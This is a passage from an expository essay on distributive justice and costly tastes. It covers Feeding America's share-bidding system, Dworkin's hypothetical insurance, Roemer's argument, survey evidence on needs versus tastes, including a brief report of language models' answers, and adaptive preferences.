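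Garg and colleagues prove limits on how far the market and the product rule can diverge when an extra unit of a good never adds more satisfaction than the one before (which excludes the dialysis case, because the first £60 does nothing on its own). The market always achieves at least 69 per cent of the highest possible Nash welfare, measured as an average rather than a raw product. When everyone has equal weight, nobody under the product rule could get more than twice as much satisfaction from another person's bundle as from their own. The product rule allows only one possible level of satisfaction for each person, which computers can find efficiently, whereas the market may have several equilibria that treat the same person very differently, and finding even one can be computationally hard.

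Equal purchasing power also causes problems when people divide burdens, because it can allow several outcomes without determining which to choose. In an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, two people divide three chores that they dislike to different degrees. The equal-budget market has four possible outcomes. In one, the first person's loss is 1 and the second's is 2, while in another the losses are reversed.

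All this weakens the idea that a concern for equality leads to markets. A planner who knew what everybody wanted could calculate the division and skip the bidding. Websites such as Spliddit do something close to this. Visitors spread 100 points over the items they want to divide, and a program uses the points to calculate a fair division. The case for a real auction is that planners usually don't know what people want.

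### Food banks that bid for food

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to more than 200 regional food banks. The economist Canice Prendergast helped redesign this process and describes the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

Until 2005, food banks waited in a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had already received relative to the number of poor people in its area, and when its turn came it could take or refuse whatever load had arrived. The charity treated every pound of food as equal, and on average it gave food banks equal pounds per client. But three-quarters of the food banks' supplies came from elsewhere, and the charity knew little about those supplies, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when it already had a warehouse full of them.

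Food banks now bid for truckloads in a currency called shares, which buys nothing else. Each gets a budget in proportion to need, so those with richer donors can't simply outspend the rest. Bidding closes twice a day, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight, the shares spent that day go back to all the food banks, again in proportion to need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or join together to split a truckload. Food banks can also bid negative amounts, earning shares for taking loads nobody wants.

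The prices showed that weight had been a poor measure of equal shares. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, largely because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Once they could choose, a quarter of food banks took less than half as many pounds as before, and another quarter took twice as many. Prendergast calls food banks that bought less than the average amount of expensive food "food poor". They got 66 per cent more cheap food and 10 per cent more expensive food than under the queue, partly because better-supplied food banks left some of their shares unspent.

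Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Small food banks acquired 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little nutritional loss. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, modelled bids from 2014 to 2017 and compared the result with a simulation of the old queue. He found a gain equivalent to 32.7 per cent more food. On average 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off, and no single food bank had a statistically significant estimated loss. But only 36 per cent of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load. Another 48 per cent came from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time, which has little to do with equal budgets.

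These figures are good evidence that equal budgets with choice can work better than equal quantities without it. They don't compare equal budgets with a division that maximizes total satisfaction or puts the worst off first. The bidders are food banks, not individuals, and the equality is roughly between poor people in different areas rather than between food banks. There is less to report about the other common example, in which business students use a fixed budget of points to bid for oversubscribed courses.

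The system was still running in November 2025, when a government shutdown disrupted programmes that supply baby formula. According to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025), a Missouri food bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares on the day that a truckload of formula went for 40,000. The winning bid for the formula, from New York, was more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. Like the claret in the first row of the table, formula was expensive because others wanted it too, but the result is harder to accept when the buyers want to feed babies. The system's designers had set up a committee to hear appeals for extra shares, but Prendergast reports that nobody had appealed by 2017.

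### Insurance against disability

Equal purchasing power disadvantages people who must spend much of it on a disability. In an example from Arneson, Smith and Jones have similar tastes, but Smith needs expensive crutches. If they have £100 each and the crutches cost £60, Smith has £40 left for everything that Jones can spend £100 on, so it seems forced to call their shares equal.

Dworkin's remedy is insurance. Suppose two neighbours can both insure their houses against earthquakes, but one spends the money on a trip instead. If an earthquake destroys both houses, she can't complain that it is unfair that only the other can afford to rebuild. Her loss is option luck, the result of a risk she chose to take. The chance to insure turns brute luck, which comes from risks people didn't choose, into option luck. But no insurer will cover a person against having been born blind. Dworkin therefore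 asks what cover people would have bought if they had equal money and knew how common each disability was, but didn't know whether they had it. The state would charge everyone the premium for the average policy through taxes and pay the benefit to those who have the disability.

Suppose 100 people have £100 each, and one of them will need an expensive treatment to stay alive. Each person's satisfaction is the square root of the money left after medical bills, or zero without the treatment. If the treatment costs £60, a premium of 60p each pays for it, and everyone has £99.40 left. People who dislike risk would buy this insurance. They would also insure against a cost of £150, since a guaranteed satisfaction of 9.92 is better than a 99 per cent chance of 10. At £5,000, the premium would be £50 and their satisfaction would be only 7.07, so they would take the risk. People who feared death more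 would pay a higher premium, but still only up to a limit.

Williams thinks this limit is a strength of the scheme. Anyone who gives the worst off some priority, but not absolute priority, has to judge how much. As Williams and Otsuka set out his argument, the insurance market determines this from people's own attitudes to risk and the prices of treatments. That is more informative than asking a planner to choose a value of inequality aversion (ρ) by intuition, although the planner still has to guess what insurance people would have bought.

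The scheme works much less well for Sen's disabled person, who gets half as much satisfaction from every income. An insurance buyer who cared only about expected satisfaction, and whose satisfaction followed the square root of income, wouldn't buy cover against this, because a pound would give her more satisfaction if she turned out not to be disabled. She would want cover only if returns diminished faster than in the logarithmic case. Insurance is good at replacing lost wages and paying for crutches, but it may do nothing for a person who gets less satisfaction from the same income.

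Pomona College raises two further doubts. First, a policy nobody bought can't turn brute luck into option luck, because nobody exercised an option. This seems right, and it means that the scheme estimates fair compensation rather than recording people's choices. Second, the average policy may not pay for a disabled person's food, clothing and housing. Dworkin could answer that people would insure those first, but if they wouldn't, he has to accept the shortfall.

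### Why not insure against claret?

Dworkin's insurance buyers know their ambitions and what these will cost, but not their disabilities. Someone who already knows he loves claret has no uncertainty to insure against, so an insurer would charge him the full cost of the wine. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* ask why the buyers should know their ambitions but not their disabilities, and why they can insure against being blind but not against needing plovers' eggs.

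Part of the answer is Dworkin's view that tastes belong to the person and disabilities to the circumstances. Another part is practical, since people who didn't know what they wanted from life could hardly decide how much insurance to buy. A pianist and a singer, for example, would pay different amounts to insure their fingers. But this practical reason doesn't justify so sharp a line between tastes and disabilities. Harsanyi's chooser doesn't know his own tastes either, but he can still choose by imagining each person's tastes in turn. A buyer might also know that music will matter to him but not whether he will love the guitar or the opera. He could then insure against developing the more expensive taste for opera. Dworkin already allows insurance for some tastes, since he makes an exception for people who can't bear tap water and wish they could.

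Letting people insure against expensive tastes might change less than either side expects, though. A taste that quadruples the cost of satisfaction works like the disability in Sen's example. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of money, a buyer who cares only about expected satisfaction won't spend anything on insuring against it. Whether a condition is a taste or a disability may therefore matter less here than whether it adds a fixed expense or reduces the satisfaction gained from every pound.

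### Before or after the risk

People who become blind may still envy the sighted after the insurer has paid them. Otsuka argues that a believer in equal resources should find this troubling unless the blind people could have bought reasonably priced insurance that made up for the whole loss. Dworkin replies that equality requires people to be "equally situated with respect to risk", but doesn't require them to be equal once the outcome is known.

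Otsuka tests this reply with a case in which everyone faces the same risk of a terrible mental illness, and the only available insurance is very expensive and pays for treatment that barely works. Then someone discovers a miracle cure, and cheap insurance covers it. Otsuka thinks the discovery brings society closer to equality. Dworkin thinks society was already equal and remains so, because people faced the same risk and had the same chance to insure both before and after the discovery.

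Williams defends Dworkin by separating two kinds of judgment about justice. One guides decisions about distribution, so it gives no grounds for criticism if nobody can do anything about the illness. The other assesses how good or bad a state of affairs is, even if nobody can change it. On this account, Dworkin's theory concerns the first kind and Otsuka's judgment is of the second, so they don't conflict. This defends Dworkin's consistency, but it means accepting that his theory leaves out a kind of inequality that many people care about.

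Otsuka's other argument is harder to answer. Dworkin would tax inheritances heavily but leave some inequality, on the ground that people could have insured against inheriting little. By the same reasoning, Otsuka says, the castaways could start the auction with random and unequal piles of clamshells, as long as they could first have insured against getting a small pile. Yet Dworkin says the auction would have no appeal if they began with different amounts of money. But Otsuka's own standard is very demanding. He accepts that compensating people fully after the event would require "mutually shared misery" in a world where some disabilities are impossible or enormously expensive to compensate for. He would let other values outweigh equality in such cases, an option Dworkin rejects.

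### Roemer's hidden resources

The economist John Roemer tried to show that equality of resources isn't a separate ideal from equality of satisfaction. In *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986), he lists conditions that any method of equalizing resources should meet, and proves that only one method, equalizing satisfaction, meets them all across a wide range of cases.

His motivating story is about Andrea and Bob. Bob gets less satisfaction from corn because his endorphin levels are lower. Someone who wants equal resources might not care that Bob is less satisfied, but endorphins look like a resource too, so his shortage of them is a reason to give him more corn.

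The same move can redescribe any costly desire as a shortage of resources. In the earlier example, the wine drinker's satisfaction is his money divided by 4. We could equally say that he turns money into satisfaction as the bean eater does, but has a quarter as much of some hidden ingredient. Dworkin's reason for refusing to pay for such desires then no longer applies.

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, replies that Roemer's conditions assume what he wants to prove. One condition is that nobody's satisfaction should fall when there is more to divide. A believer in equal resources would require instead that nobody's bundle get smaller. Roemer's argument depends most on a condition about consistency. Suppose a planner has already divided some goods, and the ways of dividing the rest would produce the same satisfactions as in some other case. Roemer requires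 her to divide the rest as she would in that other case, even if the goods are different and no hidden ingredient connects them. The natural reason to accept this is that satisfaction is all that matters, which Dworkin denies.

Scanlon is right about the theorem. By his account, Roemer himself concludes that a theory of justice must consider which goods it distributes, not that it must equalize satisfaction. Scanlon suggests basing the list of goods on interests that people share, such as food, shelter and education. The list could include the freedom to practise a religion without any guarantee that believers and unbelievers would get the same satisfaction from it.

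The criticism doesn't refute the story about Bob, however. Dworkin counts mental and physical powers as resources, so it is hard to see how he could ignore a shortage of endorphins. And if a love of claret also has a cause in the brain, he can't distinguish the two by their chemistry. He has to say that Bob would want more endorphins and that the claret lover wouldn't want to lose his taste for claret. That brings back all the difficulties of asking people how they regard their own desires.

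### Less satisfied with the same share

Equal shares leave people with costly tastes less satisfied, whether or not they chose those tastes. The product rule does the same, because rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change the allocation it selects. This protects the rule against exaggeration and utility monsters, but it also means that a person gets nothing extra if depression reduces their enjoyment of everything to a tenth.

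Sometimes a larger budget wouldn't help. In the first row of the table, each of the two claret drinkers gets five bottles. Suppose the planner takes 60 tokens from the beer drinker and gives the claret drinkers 30 each. They bid the price of claret up from 20 tokens to 26 and again get five bottles each, while the beer drinker still gets all the beer. The allocation doesn't change because the claret drinkers are competing only with each other for the ten bottles. The planner could do more for one of them only by doing less for the other, who has the same taste and may not have chosen it either.

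Paul's case is different because more money would buy him more film. The case of a Khmer speaker on an equal token quota is different too, because more tokens would let her read and write more. When a taste is costly because of the resources needed to make or process something, other people can relieve the disadvantage by giving up some of their own share, but an equal split leaves it in place.

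## What surveys and experiments show about paying for costly needs and tastes

Since the late 1970s, researchers have asked lay people whether others should give up part of their share for someone with a costly desire. The studies usually describe two people or two groups of patients and ask respondents to choose among several ways of dividing resources between them. The answers depend heavily on whether the desire is a need or a taste, a distinction that a preference-satisfaction objective ignores.

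### Grapefruit and avocados

In the best-known experiment, reported in *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked applicants to the Hebrew University, most of them aged 18 to 23, how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. Each applicant saw one version of the problem at the end of the entrance examination and had five minutes to pick a division.

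In the needs version, the men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from either. In the tastes version, Jones detests avocados but will buy any number of grapefruit at up to $1 a pound, while Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. They are in the same tax bracket, so the difference doesn't come from income. The figures are the same in both versions, but they are milligrams of the vitamin in the first and cents the men will pay in the second.

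| Division | Jones's units | Smith's units | Chose it for needs (163 people) | Chose it for tastes (122 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | 600 | 600 | 8% | 9% |
| Jones 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 600 | 900 | 0% | 4% |
| Jones 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 800 | 800 | 82% | 28% |
| Jones 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 900 | 750 | 8% | 24% |
| Jones 12 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 1,200 | 600 | 2% | 35% |

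Jones has no use for avocados, so the men compete only for the grapefruit, for which Smith's *c* is twice Jones's. The worst-off-first rule gives Jones eight grapefruit. The sum and product rules give him all twelve, as does a market in which each man starts with half of everything. Giving Jones all twelve was the most popular division for tastes, but hardly anyone chose it for needs.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then made Smith get even less out of each fruit, using new respondents each time.

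| Smith's units per fruit | Needs: equalize | Needs: maximize the total | Tastes: equalize | Tastes: maximize the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 2% | 28% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| 9.1 | 38% | 12% | not asked | not asked |

When Smith got 20 milligrams per fruit, equalizing cut Jones from eight grapefruit to four, and people supported it as strongly as before. At 9.1 milligrams, equalizing would have left Jones with two, and support fell by more than half, though only 52 people answered that version. Most respondents would apparently compensate for a costly need, but only up to a point. This is close to what Arrow said about the patient whose treatment impoverishes everyone else.

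The difference between the two versions is a problem for every preference-satisfaction objective. Schokkaert points out in *Mr. Fairmind Is Post-Welfarist* that someone who cares only about welfare levels should choose the same division in both. As with Louis and the haemophiliac, changing the planner's inequality aversion (ρ) can't solve this problem.

A defender of such objectives could reply that the two versions don't describe the same satisfactions. If Smith will pay only 50 cents, he may not care much about fruit, unlike Louis, who can't reach an ordinary level of welfare without claret, so it makes sense to give the grapefruit to the man who wants them more. Later surveys partly address this objection. Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, reports problems in which one man enjoys grapefruit more than the other. Respondents gave more fruit to the man who got less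 out of it when the fruit met a need, and less to him when it gave pleasure. But a man who gets little pleasure from grapefruit may get plenty from other things. These experiments therefore don't test the central case in the philosophical debate, someone who is less satisfied overall because his tastes are expensive.

The pattern fits Dworkin's distinction between tastes and physical powers, but not his insurance scheme. In the needs version, Smith gets half as much of the vitamins from every grapefruit, and someone who cared only about expected vitamins wouldn't buy insurance against that. Yet 82 per cent of respondents compensated Smith fully.

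Even when needs were at stake, many respondents did not equalize satisfaction. In another version, Smith needs a vitamin found only in avocados, and Jones needs half an avocado with each grapefruit. The possible pairs of satisfactions are the same as in the first table, but only 37 per cent of 110 people chose 800 each, while 38 per cent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. A likely reason is that equalizing would now leave four grapefruit that neither man could use.

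### Needs that people bring on themselves

*Equal Deeds, Different Needs* (2020) describes an experiment on whether people give less to someone who is responsible for needing more. 400 participants, selected by quota from the German population, divided a good between two imaginary people who had contributed equally to the supply but needed different amounts. On average, participants gave the needier person more than half. They gave less if that person was accountable for needing more, but still more than half.

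Bauer (2025), in *Hot Off The Press*, summarizes related studies in which people were likewise less willing to compensate someone who was accountable for needing more. Participants also ranked survival as the most important kind of need, followed by a decent life, belonging and autonomy.

These findings give some support to both sides of the philosophical debate. Responsibility weakened a claim, as Cohen would expect, but didn't cancel it, so the results don't fit the strictest luck egalitarian view. The ranking of needs fits Scanlon's idea that some interests are more urgent than others. Participants seem to have used both considerations at once, which is reasonable and suggests that the two theories conflict less than their defenders think. But all these claims were based on needs, so the results are weak evidence of how people would treat someone who cultivated an expensive taste for claret.

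### Patients who cost more to treat

Health researchers have asked more directly about cost. In a questionnaire reported in *Who cares about cost?* (1995), Nord, Richardson and colleagues asked Australians to choose between two statements. The first was that patients who can be helped at low cost should have priority. The second was that it is unfair to discriminate against people who happen to have a high-cost illness, except where costs are extremely high. Of the respondents, 81.4 per cent chose the second statement and 18.6 per cent the first. When the researchers softened the first statement to "some priority", 70 per cent still chose the second. Most people still held this view when the researchers pointed out that it meant treating fewer patients and might reduce their own chance of treatment.

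The wording may have increased support for the popular statement, since few people like to endorse something described as unfair discrimination. Its exception for extremely high costs also makes it easier to accept. The researchers then had subjects divide a budget, but left out those who had already favoured the patients who were cheapest to treat or a first-come, first-served rule, so 47 per cent of subjects never completed this exercise.

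McKie, Shrimpton and colleagues (2009) addressed several of these problems in *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care*. They brought together 41 people in the Australian state of Victoria, in six groups that included social workers, tradesmen and students. Sessions lasted between 60 and 90 minutes on average. The first main task was to discuss three principles. Afterwards, nine people thought low-cost patients should have priority, 15 thought cost should never matter, 15 thought it should matter only when extremely high, and two couldn't decide. So 30 of the 41 rejected giving priority to low-cost patients, the most cost-effective principle, although half of those 30 accepted some limit on cost.

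Participants then divided a hospital budget of $12 million between two equally serious diseases, one costing $40,000 per patient to treat and the other $20,000. They could see how many people each option would leave untreated.

| Treated, expensive disease | Treated, cheap disease | Total treated | Money for the expensive disease | People choosing this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | $0 | 3 |
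| 50 | 500 | 550 | $2 million | 7 |
| 100 | 400 | 500 | $4 million | 14 |
| 150 | 300 | 450 | $6 million | 8 |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | $8 million | 6 |

Two others preferred to treat people in order of arrival, and one couldn't choose. Nobody wanted to treat more patients with the expensive disease than with the cheap one.

As in the earlier example with two groups of patients, the first row follows the sum rule, the fourth the product rule and the fifth the worst-off-first rule. The most popular option, in the third row, is what a planner with a ρ of 0.5 would choose. Only three people maximized the number treated, but 24 of the 41 gave the expensive disease less money than the cheap one. At least 13 people therefore rejected priority for low-cost patients in the discussion but still gave high-cost patients the smaller share. Their answers may have been consistent, because many participants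 said that the important thing was to leave everyone some chance of treatment, and a small share is enough for that. McKie and colleagues note a similar result from Ubel and Loewenstein, whose subjects wanted some donor organs to go to the patients with the worst prospects.

The 41 participants were chosen for variety, so the numbers can't represent Australian opinion, and the researchers don't claim that they do. The exercise is valuable because participants had time to understand what their choices would cost. Support for low-cost priority rose from six to nine during the discussion and fell to three once compromises were available. A survey that offers only two statements would not record support for those compromises.

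### When the expensive patients have another claim

A larger Australian survey seems at first to show that people favour patients because their treatment is expensive. In *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines*, Chim, Salkeld and colleagues (2017) asked 3,080 adults to divide the national medicines budget between two groups of patients who differed in one respect, such as age or severity of illness. Both groups initially cost the same to treat, but the researchers then told 1,547 respondents that one group cost twice as much as the other.

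| Costlier group | Favoured it at equal cost | Favoured it at twice the cost | Favoured the cheaper group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disease, not moderate | 52.7% | 48.5% | 8.6% |
| Patients who are not well off | 62.3% | 64.3% | 8.5% |
| Children, not adults | 38.0% | 52.2% | 7.4% |
| Cancer, not another disease | 34.1% | 47.3% | 10.7% |
| Rare disease, not common | 26.0% | 36.5% | 24.6% |

The first column of percentages covers the whole sample, and the other two cover only the people who saw the difference in cost. Support for the costlier group rose in every comparison that included a cost difference, except the one about severity.

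The safest reading of the survey is that people don't withdraw support from a group just because it costs twice as much, not that they think a high price strengthens a claim. Someone who wants to treat equal numbers from two groups has to give the costlier one two-thirds of the money, and that may have counted as favouring it. The costlier group also usually had a further claim, such as poverty or childhood. The rare-disease comparison comes closest to testing cost alone, because more people favoured the common disease when the two cost the same to treat. When the rare disease cost twice as much, more people favoured the rare one. The paper lists an affiliation with Alexion, a pharmaceutical company, though the survey adapted an earlier British design.

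People's general principles are also a poor guide to their choices. *Who should receive treatment?* (Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer, 2018) surveyed 261 Dutch adults and found that nearly 65 per cent held an "equal right to healthcare" view, which opposes ranking patients by anything except need. Of the survey's 14 statements, respondents agreed least with the one about withholding treatments that are very costly for the health they produce. Yet 75.9 per cent were willing to put one treatment or group ahead of another in at least one of four scenarios, for instance children ahead of the elderly. None of the scenarios concerned cost, so people may object to ranking by cost more than to ranking by age.

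### Adding or multiplying the gains

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum rule with the product rule directly. They asked adults in the United States to imagine a health department choosing between proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one example, the proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
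|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum rule selects the second proposal and the product rule selects the third. Participants chose the proposal they considered the best compromise. When the rules disagreed and participants had charts to help them, 67 to 76 per cent of responses matched the product rule and 11 to 18 per cent matched the sum rule. Without charts, 54 per cent matched the product rule and 17 per cent matched the sum rule.

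When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants chose it in between 64 and 76 per cent of responses with charts, but in only 42 per cent without them, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Moore and colleagues also found that the product rule did better than the worst-off-first rule and better than a sum with a penalty for inequality. They cite earlier experiments, by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, in which people preferred the greatest total to the best result for the worst off. These results suggest that people want to avoid leaving anyone with almost nothing but wouldn't always put the worst off first.

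However, asking for the "best compromise" may itself favour an even division, since a proposal that gives one group a dollar hardly sounds like a compromise. The proposals also list what each group would gain, but not how well off it was to begin with or what it would cost to give it more. The preference for the product rule might therefore not carry over to cases where one group gains little because its desires are costly. In the needs version of the fruit problem, only 2 per cent chose the division that the product rule requires.

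The researchers asked language models the same questions, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4 favoured the product rule over the sum rule even more strongly than people did. But when both rules supported the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it no more often than chance in three of the main test's four conditions. It did better on a second set of problems with more varied numbers. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models matched people's choices less well.

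If GPT-4 had been multiplying the gains, it would have had no trouble when the rules agreed, so its apparent preference for the product rule probably came from something else, such as a bias toward equal numbers. These models are also several generations old. Even a perfect match with the human answers would not show whether a model distinguishes needs from tastes, because the problems contain neither.

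### Framing and who is asked

McKie and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which people's answers depended on when they learned that one patient would be on dialysis. Abellan-Perpiñán and Prades asked people to divide money between John, whose life doctors could extend for one million pesetas a year, and Andrew, for whom each extra year cost two million. About 74 per cent gave both men 16.6 more years, which meant spending twice as much on Andrew, and only 4 per cent spent more on John. When told afterwards that Andrew would spend those years on dialysis, 84 per cent kept their original answer. But in a second group, who heard about the dialysis at the start, only 29 per cent gave the men equal years and 27 per cent spent more on John.

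Both groups ended up with the same facts. People in the first group may have already committed to treating the men equally and felt it would be callous to take years from Andrew because he was ill. Whatever the reason, neither percentage shows a fixed public view of what a patient on dialysis should get.

The context of a problem can affect people's answers more than their training does. Faravelli, in *How Context Matters*, gave students of economics and sociology a problem that set efficiency against equality. The economics students were less likely than the sociology students to favour equality when the problem came with almost no background, but this difference disappeared when it had a meaningful context. This fits Yaari and Bar-Hillel's finding that economists in Israel and the United States divided the fruit much as the university applicants did when the problem was about needs.

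Elsewhere, respondents' background seems to matter more. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) found that MBA students at an Ivy League university were far more responsive to efficiency when redistributing earnings than representative samples of Americans, who hardly responded to it. If people like these students go on to set budgets, they may choose rules closer to the sum rule than most of the public would like.

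A common complaint about such surveys is that the answers have no real consequences. Hufe and Weishaar tested this concern in *Just Cheap Talk?* by letting some respondents' choices determine a real person's monthly earnings, from $500 to $5,700. The results were almost identical to those from a hypothetical survey. That is reassuring, but people have clear ideas about pay, and their answers to questions about illness or tastes may be less steady.

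### From what people approve of to what is fair

Yaari and Bar-Hillel think we should test theories of justice against people's moral judgments. Philosophers already do something similar when they appeal to what nearly everybody thinks about Louis, and if such reactions count at all, it is better to collect them from hundreds of people than from a few philosophers. Schokkaert quotes an opponent, the economist Bossert, who denies that a "vote" among uninformed people can settle ethical questions.

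Oregon's telephone survey gives reason for caution, because people rated life with disabilities they didn't have lower than disabled people did. Someone who has never loved an expensive art form may also misjudge what it would be like to go without it, in this case by underestimating the loss. Self-interest could also influence people's answers. Anyone can imagine needing costly medical treatment, but people with ordinary tastes can expect to pay for other people's claret without ever wanting any themselves. This can't fully explain the fruit experiment, where respondents had nothing to gain, but it could affect how people vote on a real subsidy.

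Reasons are more useful than percentages here, because they can be assessed however many people hold them. McKie's participants said that a health service should not leave any group of patients without hope, and a defender of the sum rule has to answer that argument. There are fewer reasons to assess about tastes, because only a minority of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents wrote down a reason for their choice. Someone who thinks Paul should get help with his photography therefore has few arguments to answer, even though the majority disagrees.

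## Cheap desires, lowered expectations and digital minds

The surveys asked what people owe to someone who needs more than they do, but a planner will also meet people who need less. A cheap taste is a desire that takes fewer resources than other people's to satisfy to the same degree, so its *c* is lower.

Suppose 100 people share £10,000. Ninety-nine of them have a *c* of 1 and the hundredth has a *c* of 0.25. With an equal share of £100, his satisfaction is 400 and everyone else's is 100. Under the sum rule, he gets all the money. If satisfaction is instead the square root of *x*/*c*, the sum rule gives him about £388 and the others about £97 each. A planner who equalizes satisfaction cuts his share from £100 to about £25. On the original measure, his satisfaction then falls from 400 to about 101, and everyone else's rises by less than one unit.

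When one person in a hundred had expensive tastes, with a *c* of 4, equalizing satisfaction helped him greatly and cost each of the others about £3. Here it takes three-quarters of one person's share and gives each of the others 76p. Someone who supports equal satisfaction because it helps people who are badly off has little reason to want it in this case.

"Easily satisfied" can also describe someone who wants only a little. If £20 satisfies a person completely, the sum rule gives him £20 and no more, because another pound would add nothing. A cheap taste brings a larger share only if more money keeps increasing the person's satisfaction.

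### Tiny Tim and Jude

Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Cohen's example, owes his satisfaction to his temperament. Suppose it gives him 50 units of satisfaction before he gets any money, another boy starts with none, and each pound adds one unit for either boy. A planner who divides £100 to make them equally satisfied gives Tim £25 and the other boy £75, so Tim can't afford a £40 wheelchair. Under the sum rule, his cheerfulness doesn't count against him, because he has the 50 units however the planner divides the money. But the rule doesn't guarantee him a wheelchair either, since a boy who is happy anyway may gain less from one than someone else would gain from the £40.

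Cohen would give Tim the wheelchair anyway. A defender of equal welfare could say that wheelchairs should be handed out without asking, because disability usually makes people less happy and checking each case would cost too much. Cohen finds this unpersuasive because it explains why officials don't ask Tim how happy he is, but not why most people would still give him the wheelchair if they knew. Cohen allows that if the able-bodied people around Tim were miserable and money could cure their misery, their needs might come before his.

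Tim's case is a stronger objection to measuring satisfaction by enjoyment than to measuring it by preferences. Tim may be cheerful and still want very much to get around, and a preference-satisfaction objective counts that unmet desire. It would overlook him only if he no longer wanted to get around.

Jude, an example Cohen borrows from Dworkin, began with very modest desires. Then he read Hemingway and cultivated a desire to watch bullfights. He now needs more than he used to, but still less than other people. Suppose ten people share £1,000, nine have a *c* of 1, and Jude's *c* has risen from 0.25 to 0.5.

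| View | Jude's share | Jude's satisfaction | Satisfaction of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | £1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Equal satisfaction | £53 | 105 | 105 |
| Equal opportunity for welfare (Arneson) | £27 | 54 | 108 |
| Equal resources (Dworkin) | £100 | 200 | 100 |
| Equal access to advantage (Cohen) | Between £53 and £100 | Between 105 and 200 | Between 100 and 105 |

Jude needed only £27 to be as satisfied as everyone else until he read Hemingway and acquired a taste that requires travel to Spain. Equal opportunity for welfare leaves him with £27 because he could have avoided the new taste. Equal resources takes no account of his tastes or how he acquired them. Cohen rejects both approaches. If Jude gets the money for the trip, he still has fewer resources than other people and is no more satisfied than they are, so it is hard to say he has too much. But Cohen also thinks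 it reasonable for Jude to accept some deduction from a normal share, because he is so easily satisfied. He doesn't say how large the deduction should be.

Leaving Jude with £27 seems harsh. Unlike Louis, who wanted more than an equal share, Jude wants only about half of one. He has to manage on so little only because he was once content with it, and a planner who treats people this way gives them a reason to hide modest tastes. Cohen is uneasy about his own answer, though, because it depends on counting both resources and satisfaction as advantages, a mixture he considers a suspect feature of his theory.

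### Learning to want little

Many people want little because they have never had much. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has adjusted it to what they can get. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. *Sour grapes*, an essay by the political theorist Jon Elster in Sen and Williams's 1982 collection, points out that a utilitarian sees no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason to keep them from him.

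Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen doesn't think this person is doing well. He adds that people may lack "the courage to desire" what more fortunate people want with confidence, and that they can still value things they have learned to be happy without.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes a survey that Sen cites. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although the widows tended to have worse health and nutrition. Nussbaum suggests that privilege has the opposite effect to deprivation, because people used to being looked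 after may be unusually discontented when the care stops. A planner who relied on complaints would then give too much to the men and too little to the women. The survey measured how people rated their health, not what they wanted, but it is good evidence that people can get used to being badly off.

Low expectations can hurt people even under the sum rule, which usually favours cheap desires. Suppose a planner has £100 for two women and measures each woman's satisfaction by the fraction of her wants that she can afford. One wants £120 worth of things, and the other, who has always been poor, wants only £20 worth. If the planner equalizes satisfaction, the poor woman gets £14, the other gets £86, and each can afford 71 per cent of what she wants. If the planner maximizes total satisfaction, the poor woman gets £20 and the other gets £80. Under both rules, the poor woman can get no more than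 the £20 she wants.

If the poor woman learns to want as much as the other woman, and each gets £50, each can afford 42 per cent of what she wants. Average satisfaction was 83 per cent under the sum rule, so by this measure she would have been better off if she had continued to want little.

Nussbaum saw something similar in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. She met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they were much more discontented. They asked the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they protected their food from flies and washed more often. A planner who looked only at their satisfaction at the time might have cancelled the programme. But the women were pleased with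 the changes and wouldn't have chosen to go back, so their preferences also support the programme.

Lowering one's hopes isn't always a loss. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster objects that the fox stops wanting the grapes without choosing to, unlike a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want less. Nussbaum thinks this objection is too broad. Children stop wanting to fly like birds and short adults stop hoping to be basketball stars, often without deciding to, and they are probably better off. She thinks what people stop wanting matters more than how they stop. They have a right to adequate food and to safety from violence, but not to a career in basketball. Her test is more convincing than Elster's, but it requires a list of important goods that doesn't come from people's existing preferences.

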